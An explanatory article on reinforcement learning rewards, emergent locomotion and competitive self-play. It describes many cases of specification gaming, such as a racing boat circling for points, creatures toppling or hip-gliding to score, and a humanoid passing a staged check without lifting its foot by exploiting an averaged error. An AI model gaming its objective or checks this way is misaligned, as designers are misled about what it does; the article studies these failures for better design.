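# Emergent movement and teamwork in reinforcement learning agents, and what they reveal about gaps in specified objectives

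## Rewards, learned behaviour and the gaps between them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high numerical score. The agent may control a simulated body, a flying drone or a player in a video game, or it may be a language model working through a task. Its designers write a formula that turns events into numbers, let the agent act thousands or millions of times, and run an algorithm that makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. They need not show the agent what to do. Agents trained this way have learned to run, wrestle, build shelters out of boxes and pass a ball, often when the formula included no term for shelters or passes. They have also learned behaviour that their designers did not want and had not foreseen.

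### How an agent learns from a score

An agent acts in surroundings that are in some state at any moment. For a simulated walker, the state includes the position and speed of every limb and the shape of the ground. The agent receives an observation, which may cover all or only part of the state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length survey, gives the example of a robot that cannot tell where it is in a maze from a single view, so a rule that also uses past observations can do better than one that uses only the current view. The agent then takes an action, such as a twist at each joint. The state changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The policy is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. In the systems discussed here, it is usually a neural network with many adjustable parameters, and it commonly gives probabilities for actions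 instead of a single choice, so that the agent tries different things in the same situation.

Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over time with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 ten steps away counts for about 35. Murphy gives the example of a tiny corridor with a reward at one end. At γ = 0, nothing beyond the next step counts. At γ = 1, the reward is worth the same whenever it arrives, so the agent has no reason to hurry. At γ = 0.9, the shortest route scores best. So even when everybody agrees on the reward formula, the agent's behaviour can still depend on the choice of γ.

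Much of the work on simulated bodies searches for a good policy with a family of algorithms called policy gradient methods. The algorithm lets the agent act, records the return that followed each action, and compares it with the return that the policy gets on average from that state. The difference is the action's advantage. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a walker in a certain posture usually goes on to collect a return of 10. On one try it takes a longer stride and collects 14. The advantage is +4, and the algorithm shifts the parameters so that the long stride becomes slightly more probable in that posture. On another try it drags a foot and collects 7, and foot-dragging becomes less probable. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, a paper on simulated wrestling and ball contests, give the general form, which in slightly simplified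 notation reads

g = E[ A · ∇ log π(a | o) ]

where π(a | o) is the probability that the policy assigns to action a after observation o, ∇ log π is the change of parameters that would raise that probability fastest, A is the advantage, and E is an average over many tries. The algorithm moves the parameters a small distance along g, collects fresh tries, and starts again.

Actions that precede an unusually high return become more likely, whether the extra reward comes from good balance or a bug in the simulator. The formula has no term for how the stride looks or what purpose it serves.

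### Several agents at once

The standard mathematics for a single learner treats everything else as an environment that follows fixed rules. This assumption fails when there is a second learner, because its behaviour changes as it learns. Littman's 1994 paper, *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, adopted the Markov game from game theory. A Markov game consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and all the agents' actions, and a reward function for each agent. Each agent learns to raise its own discounted return.

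Whether agents cooperate or compete depends on how their reward functions relate to each other. Under a team reward, every agent receives the same number, so they benefit from cooperating. This makes it hard to assign credit. A footballer who stands about in a winning team receives the same reward as the one who scored, and the algorithm has to work out from noisy results whose actions helped. Under a zero-sum reward, one side gains what the other loses. All other cases are called general-sum, and the agents' interests may partly overlap, like those of two drivers at a junction. Football between two learning teams combines the first two types, with a shared reward within each team and opposed rewards between the teams.

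Each agent treats the others as part of its environment, which keeps changing because the others are learning too. An action that once earned a high reward may later earn nothing. Self-play makes use of this by training an agent against current or past copies of itself. Bansal and colleagues point out that this provides an opponent of suitable strength at every stage, because the opponent improves along with the agent. Murphy is more cautious about the final result. In two-player zero-sum games with no hidden information, such as chess, self-play has been proven to converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing alone. In other games it can cycle, as when paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper and rock returns, and the resulting policy may be easy for a new opponent to beat. The proof does not cover wrestling, because both sides move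 at the same time.

### What makes a behaviour emergent

A behaviour is emergent if training produces it although no reward term specifies it and no demonstration shows it. Determining whether a behaviour is emergent therefore requires reading the reward formula, and a video of the agent is not enough, however lifelike the movement.

How far a behaviour is emergent depends on how close the rewarded quantities are to it. In the contests of Bansal and colleagues, agents learned to duck, tackle and fool opponents. For most of training, their reward depended on the result of the contest, typically 1,000 points for a win and minus 1,000 for a loss. For roughly the first 10 to 15 percent of training, though, they were also rewarded at every step for basic things such as moving towards a goal and staying upright. Staying upright was therefore rewarded directly, while ducking was not. The goalkeeper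 in a penalty shoot-out is an intermediate case. It earned an extra 500 points if it made a successful save and had touched the ball, and another 500 if it was still standing at the end. The researchers added these bonuses because they found that they made the defending look more realistic. Nobody specified how to move an arm or a leg into the path of the ball, but the bonus for touching the ball and saving it came close to rewarding that behaviour directly.

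Behaviour can be emergent and still be explainable. Littman tested his methods on a simple version of football, with two players on a four-by-five grid and one point per goal. In some positions the player with the ball has to choose at random between standing still and moving south, because a clever defender can block any fixed choice indefinitely. The reward contains no term for unpredictability, but a patient reader can work out from the rules, by hand, that it is needed.

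### The boat that did not finish the race

Designers turn their intention into a specification, which is everything that determines the score: the reward formula, the simulator, the available actions and the rules for ending an episode (one attempt at the task). Three kinds of gap can then cause problems, and their remedies differ. A specification gap is a difference between what the designers intended and what the specification rewards. A search gap is a difference between the behaviour that would score best under the specification and the behaviour that training finds. A transfer gap is a difference between how the agent behaves in training and how it behaves with partners or in situations that training did not include.

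OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known specification gap in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would take the goal to be finishing fast and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. OpenAI's researchers trained an agent on the game, assuming that the score would reflect the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

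In an invented example, each target is worth 10 points, and the course takes 100 seconds and passes 25 targets. A clean race therefore earns 250 points. A circle through the three targets in the lagoon takes 10 seconds and earns 30 points, so circling for 100 seconds earns 300.

With these numbers, a bonus of more than 50 points for crossing the line would make racing the better choice if every run ends by 100 seconds. If a boat that never finishes can continue for 200 seconds, circling earns 600 points and the bonus has to exceed 350. Discounting also changes the bonus required. At γ = 0.99 per second, with target points arriving evenly, a bonus received after 100 seconds counts for only 37 percent of its face value, so it would need to be nearly 90 points even with the shorter time limit. Whether the boat races or circles depends jointly on the target values, the time limit and the discount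 factor, so all of them should be counted as part of the specification.

### Specification gaming and ingenuity

Researchers call what the boat did specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at the AI laboratory DeepMind give the standard definition in *Specification gaming*: "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected about 60 examples by then, and they use "specification" broadly. In one example, a simulated robot that was supposed to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The fault lay in the simulated physics, about which the designer had unknowingly made an assumption.

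For the boat, Krakovna and colleagues blame a badly designed shaping reward, an extra reward for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn. In OpenAI's own telling the researchers added no such thing. They used the game's score as they found it, and the score happened to work like a shaping reward. The mathematics is the same in either case. Murphy gives a hypothetical footballer that earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it over and over. He also sets out a form of shaping that avoids the trap. Assign each state s a number Φ(s), for instance the distance covered along the course, and pay

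F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for every move from s to s′. With γ = 1, a boat that leaves a spot and comes back to it has given up on the way home whatever it gained on the way out, so a full circle earns nothing. With γ below 1 the circle still brings no profit, as long as Φ is never negative. A proof shows that extra rewards of this form leave the best policy unchanged. Targets that pay out on every pass have no such property.

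The repair helps only designers who already have a correct reward for the final outcome, and that reward can be hard to write. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent turned the red block upside down, which also raises the bottom face and is easier than picking the block up and placing it on the blue one.

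Krakovna and colleagues compare the upturned Lego block with Move 37, which AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts and turned out to be pivotal. Both solutions were unexpected products of a search and both scored well, but AlphaGo's designers wanted to win at Go, whereas nobody wanted an upturned block. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum and concede that there is no objective way to tell the good ones from the bad. They add that finding a loophole is a good sign in a contest between algorithms, where only a high score matters. If only the designers' intention separates ingenuity from gaming, it seems wise to write that intention down before training starts, because afterwards it is tempting to decide that whatever scored well was roughly what one had in mind.

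Better algorithms do not close a specification gap, and they may expose one. A weak learner might never have found the lagoon and would have driven round the course tolerably well, so the gap might have gone unnoticed.

### Falling short of the best score

Agents often learn poor policies because policy gradient methods improve a policy in small steps. Murphy notes that for many kinds of policy, these methods provably reach a local optimum, which is a policy that no small change improves. That policy may be much worse than the best one. A walker that has learned to hop, for example, might score more by running, but it will keep hopping if every small change makes it fall.

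Rare rewards make learning even harder, because if nearly every try earns zero, there are almost no better-than-usual tries to learn from. A simulated kicker that twitches its joints at random will almost never send a ball past a goalkeeper, which is why Bansal and colleagues added their early rewards for moving and standing. Two learners can also hold each other back through what Littman calls "locking up", where each settles on the best reply to the other's mediocre play and both stop improving.

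He measured the shortfall in his grid football game. He trained some policies with Q-learning, which estimates the return of every action in every state and picks the action with the highest estimate, and others with his variant, minimax-Q, which assumes that the opponent will make the most damaging reply. He then froze each policy and tested it against three opponents: a player that moved at random, a player that followed simple hand-written rules, and a challenger trained to beat that particular policy.

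| Method and training opponent | Won against random player | Won against hand-written player | Won against its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, random player | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| Q-learning, another Q-learner | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0.0% |
| Minimax-Q, random player | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, another minimax-Q learner | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |

Because the game is fair, an ideal policy would at least break even against any opponent. Minimax-Q would reach such a policy in the limit, but after a million steps of training its two policies won only 35.0 and 37.5 percent of games against their challengers. They fell short because training had not run long enough, not because the specification or the method was flawed.

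An odd habit in a trained agent is therefore weak evidence about its reward, because the specification may favour the habit or the search may have failed to find a higher-scoring behaviour. Scoring the intended behaviour under the same formula can show which happened. The specification is at fault if the odd behaviour scores higher, whereas a higher score for the intended behaviour means the search missed it. OpenAI could make this comparison for the boat because it had scores from human players.

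### New situations and new partners

The top row of the table shows a different problem, which is that a policy can fail against opponents it did not meet in training. Littman's Q-learner that trained against a random player won 99.4 percent of its games against that player, and won them faster than any of the others. Against the hand-written rules it won only 26.1 percent, although its reward and policy were the same and only the opponent had changed. Teams face the same risk with partners, since a player that has always passed to one team-mate has had no chance to learn where another one runs. In new surroundings, an agent can also keep its skills but competently pursue the wrong goal, even though its training reward was correct. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

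The zeros in the last column have two causes. Each challenger was trained only to beat one frozen policy, which is a harsher test than an unfamiliar opponent would be. Also, Q-learning as Littman used it produces fixed choices, and every fixed attack in this game has a perfect defence, so those policies were beatable from the start. The 76.3 percent in the second row is also somewhat suspect. Littman found that this policy had by luck learned a defence that was perfect against the hand-written player, and he thought a slightly different opponent would have reversed the ranking of the two Q-learners.

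## Simulated bodies that learn to walk, run and jump

Designers who want a simulated body to walk tend to reward it for moving forward and leave the gait to training, because speed is easier to measure in a simulator than walking is. Whether the body learns a recognisable walk depends on what else the designer specified and on how many other ways of moving forward the simulator allows.

### Tall bodies that fall over

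Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, ran into this problem in 1994. He used artificial evolution, in which a program scores a population of creatures, keeps those with the highest scores and copies them with random changes. His creatures were made of connected blocks, and both the body and the network that drove its joints could change. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes from researchers in the field, describes his first attempt at movement on land. The program scored each creature on its average ground speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motion, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to keep moving.

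A rigid pole 10 metres tall that topples about its foot moves its centre of mass 5 metres sideways, an average of 0.5 metres per second over ten seconds. A pole twice as tall scores twice as much. Any extra height therefore raises the score, while a partly formed leg may not. Sims closed this gap in the objective by letting each creature collapse and measuring its speed only after its centre of mass had stopped sinking.

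Fixing one gap in an objective can open another, as Peter Krcah found when he bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. Most of the resulting creatures were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally one was a tall tower that never moved. To fix this, Krcah instead scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some creatures then scored nearly ten times better, but they were long poles with heavy tops that kicked off, fell head first and swung their foot into the air.

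Other exploits that Lehman and colleagues collected came from faulty physics. Some of Sims's swimmers twitched small body parts very fast because the simulator's approximate calculations gave them energy from nothing. In a later project, soft-bodied robots shrank to a few cells, which made the simulator take coarser time steps. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the force that corrected the error pushed them along. Sims's web page about his project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, points to a video of outtakes with more such exploits.

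### Obstacle courses for three bodies

By 2017, researchers usually dealt with such problems by tuning the reward by hand or giving the agent recorded movements to copy. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) instead kept the reward simple and made the ground difficult. On flat ground, many odd gaits score about equally well, and training may settle on one that works only there. The DeepMind researchers expected varied ground to widen the score gap between such gaits and sturdier ones.

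All three bodies were simulated in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The planar walker has two legs and six powered joints, and cannot move sideways. The quadruped has four legs and eight powered joints, and the humanoid has 21 powered degrees of freedom. For every episode, a program generated a new course from hurdles, gaps, hills, ramps, walls to walk around, and hanging platforms to jump on or crouch under. The learning algorithm was a policy gradient method that penalises large changes to the policy in a single update. It ran on many simulations in parallel.

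The policy consisted of two networks. The first received only information about the body, such as joint angles, joint speeds and, for the quadruped and humanoid, readings from contact and balance sensors. The second received only information about the track, mainly the height of the ground at a set of points, and adjusted the first network's output. For the planar walker, there were 50 such points, from 2 metres behind it to 8 metres ahead. The first network could learn to step while the second learned when to change the steps to suit the terrain. This policy learned much faster than a single ordinary network that received all the information at once.

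The planar walker learned to jump over gaps and hurdles nearly as tall as itself, and to crouch under platforms. It did so reliably across random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. The quadruped learned to jump, to turn left and right around walls, and to distinguish obstacles it could climb from those it had to walk around. The researchers used the same reward on every terrain.

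The order of difficulty also mattered. A beginner clears a hurdle only by accident, and this almost never happens with a tall one. Heess and colleagues trained one planar walker on courses that mixed high and low hurdles at random, and another on courses where the hurdles grew taller along the track. During training, they tested both walkers on low hurdles and on tall ones, and the walker trained on the graded courses improved faster in both tests.

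To test whether training on hurdles also makes a gait more robust, the researchers compared policies trained on hurdles with policies trained on flat ground. They changed the friction, added rubble, altered the strength of the actuators or tilted the ground, and the policies' observations did not include these changes. The hurdle-trained policies did notably better in some tests, but the researchers claim only a trend. They evaluated representative policies rather than averaging over many runs, so the results only suggest that varied training reduces the loss of performance in new conditions.

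### What the formulas reward

The appendix to the paper gives the reward per time step. In slightly simplified notation:

Planar walker: r = 10v + 0.5n − |h − 1.2| − 10·[h < 0.3] − 0.1‖u‖²

Quadruped: r = v + 0.05n − 0.01‖u‖²

Humanoid: r = min(v, 4) − 0.005(v² + w²) − 0.05y² − 0.02‖u‖² + 0.02

Here v is forward speed, and n ranges from +1 when the torso is upright to −1 when it is upside down. h is the height of the torso above the feet, and the square bracket equals 1 when h is below 0.3 and 0 otherwise. ‖u‖² is the sum of the squared commands to the joints, a measure of effort. For the humanoid, w is sideways speed, y is the distance from the centre of the track, and 4 metres per second is the usual cap on rewarded speed.

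A quadruped earns 0.05 per step for being upright and loses 0.05 for being upside down. The difference of 0.1 equals the reward for 0.1 units of forward speed, so a quadruped that slid on its back at 1.2 would outscore one that trotted at 1.0 with the same effort, by 1.15 to 1.05. The posture term is too small to matter much, so if a trained quadruped stays upright, it is presumably because its legs push better that way.

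The planar walker's formula gives the same penalty for being upside down, a loss of 1.0 per step, which is again worth 0.1 units of speed. The penalty for a low torso is much larger. A walker whose torso is within 0.3 of its feet loses at least 10.9, worth more than a whole unit of speed, so crawling is a poor strategy. The formula discourages hopping much less. Suppose a walk reaches 2.0 metres per second and a hop reaches 2.2, but the hop tilts the torso, leaves it 0.2 metres from the preferred height and takes twice the effort.

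| Term | Walk | Hop |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed, 10v | 20.00 | 22.00 |
| Upright torso, 0.5n | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Torso height, −\|h − 1.2\| | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| Effort, −0.1‖u‖² | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Total per step | 20.30 | 21.85 |

These figures are invented, but the weights are real. The hop would score higher at any speed above 2.045 metres per second, so being about 2 percent faster would outweigh all its other faults. This would be a specification gap for a designer who wanted a walk, but Heess and colleagues asked only for progress along the track, and by that standard a good hop is a success.

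How simple, then, is the "simple" reward? Heess and colleagues took the formulas over from earlier work with small changes and say that they did not tune them carefully. Still, the planar walker earns reward for holding its torso upright and at a set height, so its upright posture is not emergent. Jumping, crouching and turning are, because no term mentions them. The planar walker even has to crouch against its own posture term. Lowering the torso by half a metre costs 0.5 per step, which is far less than the loss from standing still in front of a platform. Likewise a humanoid that steps around a wall pays a small penalty for leaving the centre of the track. (The paper describes the same penalty for the quadruped, but the printed formula has no such term.)

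The terrain also encourages behavior that a reward term would otherwise have to specify. Putting a hurdle across the only way forward more or less amounts to asking for a jump, and a strong opponent can serve the same purpose. The result is still useful, since building a hurdle is easier than writing a formula for a good jump. But describing the specification as "forward speed" leaves out the five kinds of obstacle it also includes.

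### The humanoid and the rule for ending an episode

Results for the humanoid varied widely between random seeds under otherwise identical settings. Heess and colleagues write that this body is prone to "exploit redundancies in the task specification" or get stuck in local optima, producing gaits they call entertaining but visually unsatisfactory. They did get several good agents on each terrain, some of them pleasant to watch, but those agents alone would give too favorable a picture of what the reward does by itself.

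Some of the agents with odd gaits learned more slowly or ended with lower scores, which points to a search gap. Others scored as well as the rest, so the formula rewards their gaits equally. The only thing it measures about the arms is effort. A command of size 1 to a single arm joint lowers the reward by 0.02 per step, about as much as an extra 0.02 metres per second adds. If waving an arm helps the humanoid balance and gain that much speed, waving is the better policy under this formula.

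An episode ends when the humanoid falls, and this rule has more influence than most of the terms in the reward formula, though it isn't part of the formula. Heess and colleagues tried two definitions of a fall. In one, the head is less than 0.9 metres from the feet, and in the other, it is less than 1.1 metres from the ground. Read literally, the first would let a humanoid lie at full length. A humanoid that runs at the capped speed earns at most 3.94 points per step, so falling with 100 steps to go loses it up to 394 points before discounting. The bonus of 0.02 for each step without a fall accounts for 2 of those points.

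*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, describes what happened when Batra and colleagues removed this cutoff rule. The team wanted as many different humanoid gaits as possible and sorted them by the share of time each foot touched the ground. A share of zero seemed impossible. Without the cutoff, the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to propel itself with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air and hardly touching the ground with its feet.

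Designers mostly use the cutoff to save computation and make credit easier to assign. Without it, a robot that walks well for ten seconds and then thrashes on the floor collects penalties for the thrashing, which lower the estimated value of the good steps before it. The cutoff speeds up learning, but it also excludes a whole family of gaits that perhaps no one had thought about.

Whether hip-gliding counts as gaming the objective depends on what the researchers wanted. Lehman and colleagues describe a six-legged robot that was given the same supposedly impossible task, flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. They list this among valid solutions that exceeded expectations, because the researchers were looking for ways to walk with damaged legs.

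### How small changes in set-up alter the gait

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) varied such design choices one at a time on standard simulated bodies, with ten training runs for each setting. For a two-legged walker, they tried survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, a fixed reward for every time step without a fall, then tested every policy without the bonus. A bonus of 1 clearly did best. With no bonus, agents tended to get stuck falling forward, and with a bonus of 5, the walker balanced but never took a step.

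A robot that walks for a whole episode collects the same bonus as one that stands still and also earns the reward for speed, so walking is the better policy at any bonus. The motionless walker doesn't learn to walk because its early attempts can earn less than standing still. Suppose that standing still lasts for the full 1,000 steps, while a clumsy first attempt at walking earns 1 per step for speed and ends in a fall after 200. With a bonus of 5, standing earns 5,000 and the attempt earns 1,200. With a bonus of 1, the totals are 1,000 and 400. The larger bonus thus widens the gap from 600 to 3,800. Reda and colleagues accordingly describe both failures as local optima.

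Reda and colleagues cite experiments in which another researcher scaled the strength limits of the joints between 0.6 and 1.6 times their usual values. Stronger joints brought higher scores, while very weak ones left the agent unable to walk. But high limits tend to produce unnatural movement, so a higher score can come with a less natural gait. Reda and colleagues suggest starting with strong joints, so that the agent can discover how to walk, and then gradually weakening them.

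How well a policy transferred depended on the starting positions used in training. The walker normally begins each episode in almost the same pose, and policies trained that way scored about 2,459. When the test let each joint start anywhere in its range, their score fell to 10. Policies trained with the wider range of starts scored 585 in the same test, enough to walk, but poorly. All these experiments used fairly simple bodies and mostly a single learning algorithm, and the researchers warn that other algorithms may respond differently.

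### Natural gaits on real robots

An odd gait can break a physical robot's hardware, so engineers specify far more than forward speed. Some reward terms correct faults seen in earlier policies. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), a project on four-legged robots, earlier policies drove joints to their limits for a single time step and scraped the lower legs along the ground when walking backwards, so the researchers added a penalty for each. They also reward foot clearance, time in the air and a regular pattern of foot contacts, and penalise hard impacts. For humanoids, *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) rewards the time a foot spends in the air, to discourage shuffling, and penalises sliding feet and an overly wide stance.

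Adding reward terms creates more ways to score without walking. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) describes a robot that has to place its feet on a sequence of targets. The robot earns reward for keeping its feet on earlier targets, not slipping and moving smoothly. It can earn the maximum for all three without moving, so the researchers added a reward for starting to swing a leg.

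Recorded human movement offers an alternative to specifying every detail of good movement in the reward. In *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) used about three hours of motion capture to train walking policies for three humanoid robots, including two versions of Boston Dynamics' Atlas. They trained a teacher policy to reproduce the recorded whole-body movements, then trained a second policy to imitate the teacher using only the robot's own body sensors and a command for speed and direction. Further reinforcement learning mixed the task of following arbitrary commands, including some that the recordings hardly cover, with the task of staying close to the recordings to keep the style from drifting.

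On a real Atlas, this policy swung its arms in time with its legs, straightened its knees and rolled its feet from heel to toe. A policy trained by reinforcement learning without human data coordinated its arms and legs less well and lacked the clear knee-locking and heel-to-toe roll, though Zhang and colleagues found the two comparable in robustness and response to commands. They conclude that human-like features do not necessarily emerge even in very capable controllers. They measured naturalness numerically by closeness to the recordings, which favours the policy trained on them. Even so, the visible differences in gait suggest that rewarding robust forward movement is not enough to produce a human walk.

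Other teams use an adversarial motion prior. A second network learns to distinguish the robot's movements from recorded ones, and the policy receives a style reward for movements that the network cannot tell from the recordings. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) uses recordings from 127 clips of people walking, adapted to the robot's joints. *PRIOR* (2026) blends pieces of motion capture into moving targets for the joints instead of using a second network. Researchers have also used motion capture to train simulated footballers.

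A style reward can improve control as well as appearance. In *Learning Natural and Robust Hexapod Locomotion over Complex Terrains via Motion Priors* (2025), a simulated six-legged robot trained without a style reward moved jerkily and strayed from the commanded speed. But copying does not suit every movement. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used motion priors for regular, stable gaits and left them out for highly dynamic ones, which it found depended more on freedom to search for a solution.

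The same team randomised the simulator's friction, added mass, motor strength, joint damping and delays throughout training, before moving its policies to a real pair of robot legs. A trick that relies on one exact value of friction then fails in most episodes and earns little reward. The real robot provides a further check, because it will not reproduce a bug in the simulator. Heess and colleagues applied much the same idea of variation to terrain.

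### Exploits that remain

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) is unusually frank about exploits in a current training set-up. It is a single-author preprint about one series of policies for a simulated humanoid, so it cannot show how common such failures are, but the mechanisms are easy to follow. At one stage Bora removed the penalty on twisting the waist, because the settings came from a robot that turns differently. The humanoid then kept its waist twisted to the 45-degree limit at every step. This version earned more reward than the corrected one (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (2.8 against 5.3 percent). The reward totals may not be strictly comparable, since the correction changed the formula, but anyone choosing between the versions by these figures would have picked the one with the twisted waist.

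The humanoid also crept forward when commanded to stand still. Its reward for following that command was exp(−v²/0.25), where v is its speed in metres per second. This reward changes little near zero speed. A drift of 0.05 metres per second lowers it by only 1 percent, and a drift of 0.2 lowers it by about 15 percent. If a small step forward makes balancing even slightly easier, creeping earns more reward than standing still. Bora added a penalty of 1.5 times the speed, which subtracts 0.075 at a drift of 0.05, and the drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04.

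His most instructive failure came in training that got harder in stages, like the rising hurdles of Heess and colleagues. The humanoid had to copy a target movement in which it lifted one leg, and the required lift grew whenever its average joint error stayed below 0.25 radians. It passed all seven checks without lifting the foot. One hip missed its target by 59 degrees, or about 1.03 radians, but the error was averaged over ten joints and the whole movement. An error of that size in one joint for 30 percent of the time adds only 0.03 radians to the average. A hurdle is harder to pass without learning the skill, because a walker that fails to clear it cannot move past it.

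Bora made seven changes to the rewards, starting positions and exploration, but none got the robot to stand on one leg. The robot could not follow the target movement without falling, because the movement put its centre of mass 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot. After he tilted the supporting leg by 20 degrees in the target, playing the movement back through the joints was enough to keep the other foot off the ground.

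## Wrestling and blocking contests between two agents

Bansal and colleagues had agents compete with each other because an opponent gets harder to beat as it learns, whereas a hurdle keeps the height its designer gave it. Unlike Heess and colleagues, they kept the simulated world simple and argued that a second learner would make it demanding. They compared this with Go, a board game with short rules whose strategy is very difficult because of the other player.

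### Four contests

The contests use two types of body in the MuJoCo simulator, a four-legged "ant" with 8 powered joints and a humanoid with 17. Each agent observes its own body and its opponent's position.

| Contest | Task | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Run to goal | Two agents start face to face, each with a goal behind the other | 1,000 for the first to arrive, −1,000 for the other; −1,000 each if neither arrives |
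| You shall not pass | A runner tries to get past a blocker | Runner: 1,000 or −1,000. Blocker: 1,000 for stopping the runner and standing at the end, 0 for stopping it but not standing, −1,000 for failing |
| Sumo | Knock the other agent down or push it out of a round ring | 1,000 for the winner, −1,000 for the loser; −1,000 each for a draw |
| Kick and defend | A penalty shoot-out | 1,000 or −1,000, plus up to two bonuses of 500 for a successful defender |

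The defender's bonuses for touching the ball and staying on its feet close a gap in the specified objective. Without them, a defender lying on the ground while the ball rolls wide would get the same reward as one that makes a save. The blocker's reward closes a similar gap by giving a fallen blocker nothing for stopping the runner.

Different training runs often produced different styles. Ants used their legs to topple each other. Humanoid blockers learned to raise a hand, and runners eventually learned to duck under it. In one sumo run, an agent charged and its opponent stepped aside at the edge of the ring. Kickers moved quickly left and right near the ball to fool the defender.

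Some of this skill carried over to a task without an opponent. Bansal and colleagues took an agent trained in sumo and pushed it with simulated wind, which it had never encountered. At the weakest force it stayed upright for 372 steps on average, against 179 for an agent trained only to walk. At the strongest, the figures were 123 and 95.

### Fading out the early reward

Bansal and colleagues call the early reward for basic skills the exploration reward. They fade it out gradually, so that the reward at step t is

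rₜ = α·sₜ + (1 − α)·[t = T]·R

where sₜ is the exploration reward, R is the result of the contest, and the square bracket equals 1 at the final step T and 0 before it. The weight α falls in a straight line to 0 over the first 500 rounds of training (1,000 for kick and defend). In humanoid sumo, the main part of sₜ is 5 points per step for keeping the body high enough. Halfway through the fade, standing earns 2.5 points per step and a win earns 500.

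The researchers also trained agents that received the full exploration reward throughout training, in addition to the reward for the contest result. These agents lost by a clear margin to agents whose exploration reward was gradually removed. In sumo, they learned only to stand and move towards the centre. In the kicking contest, the defender learned to stand but not to defend, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it, which a properly trained defender easily stopped.

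The kicker tends to carry the ball because its reward formula subtracts both its distance from the ball and the ball's distance from the goal at every step. A hard kick moves the ball closer to the goal but farther from the kicker, whereas carrying it toward the goal keeps the kicker's distance from the ball near zero.

The sumo agents' caution takes a little more arithmetic. Suppose a bout lasts at most 500 steps, and an attack settles it at step 100. Those two numbers are invented, but the 5 points per step, the contest rewards and the discount factor of 0.995 are the real ones. Leaving out the smaller terms, a humanoid's discounted return is:

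| Outcome | Exploration reward kept | Contest result only |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and win at step 100 | 1,000 | 606 |
| Stand until a draw at step 500 | 837 | −82 |
| Attack and lose at step 100 | −212 | −606 |

If the exploration reward is kept, attacking earns more on average than standing still only when the attack succeeds more than 87 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent when the contest result is the only reward. So a reward that helps an agent get up early in training can later discourage it from attacking, even though winning still earns the most.

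### Choosing the opponents

At first, Bansal and colleagues trained each agent against the newest version of its opponent. One agent would pull ahead early, and the other never recovered. Training became more stable when each episode used a random older version of the opponent. Each agent then met opponents of mixed strength and had to keep beating strategies it had already learned to beat.

They also tested how far back to reach. If the newest version is number v, the opponent comes at random from the versions between δv and v, so δ = 0.5 means the newer half of the history. Agents trained with four values of δ then fought each other in sumo, with these average win rates:

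| Opponents used in training | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Newest only (δ = 1) | 25% | 34% |
| Newest fifth (δ = 0.8) | 40% | 36% |
| Newest half (δ = 0.5) | 63% | 36% |
| Whole history (δ = 0) | 35% | 50% |

Bansal and colleagues suggest that an ant moving at random is still a decent opponent in a small ring, whereas an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps and gives its opponent no useful practice.

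Later work looked for better ways to choose opponents than drawing them at random. Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, showed that training against the newest opponent makes agents cycle through the same strategies even in Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. They train several agents at once and pair each with the opponent in the group it currently does worst against. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a compromise that draws past opponents at random but favours the more challenging ones. Well-matched opponents can also produce long chains of strategy and counter-strategy, as in simulated hide-and-seek.

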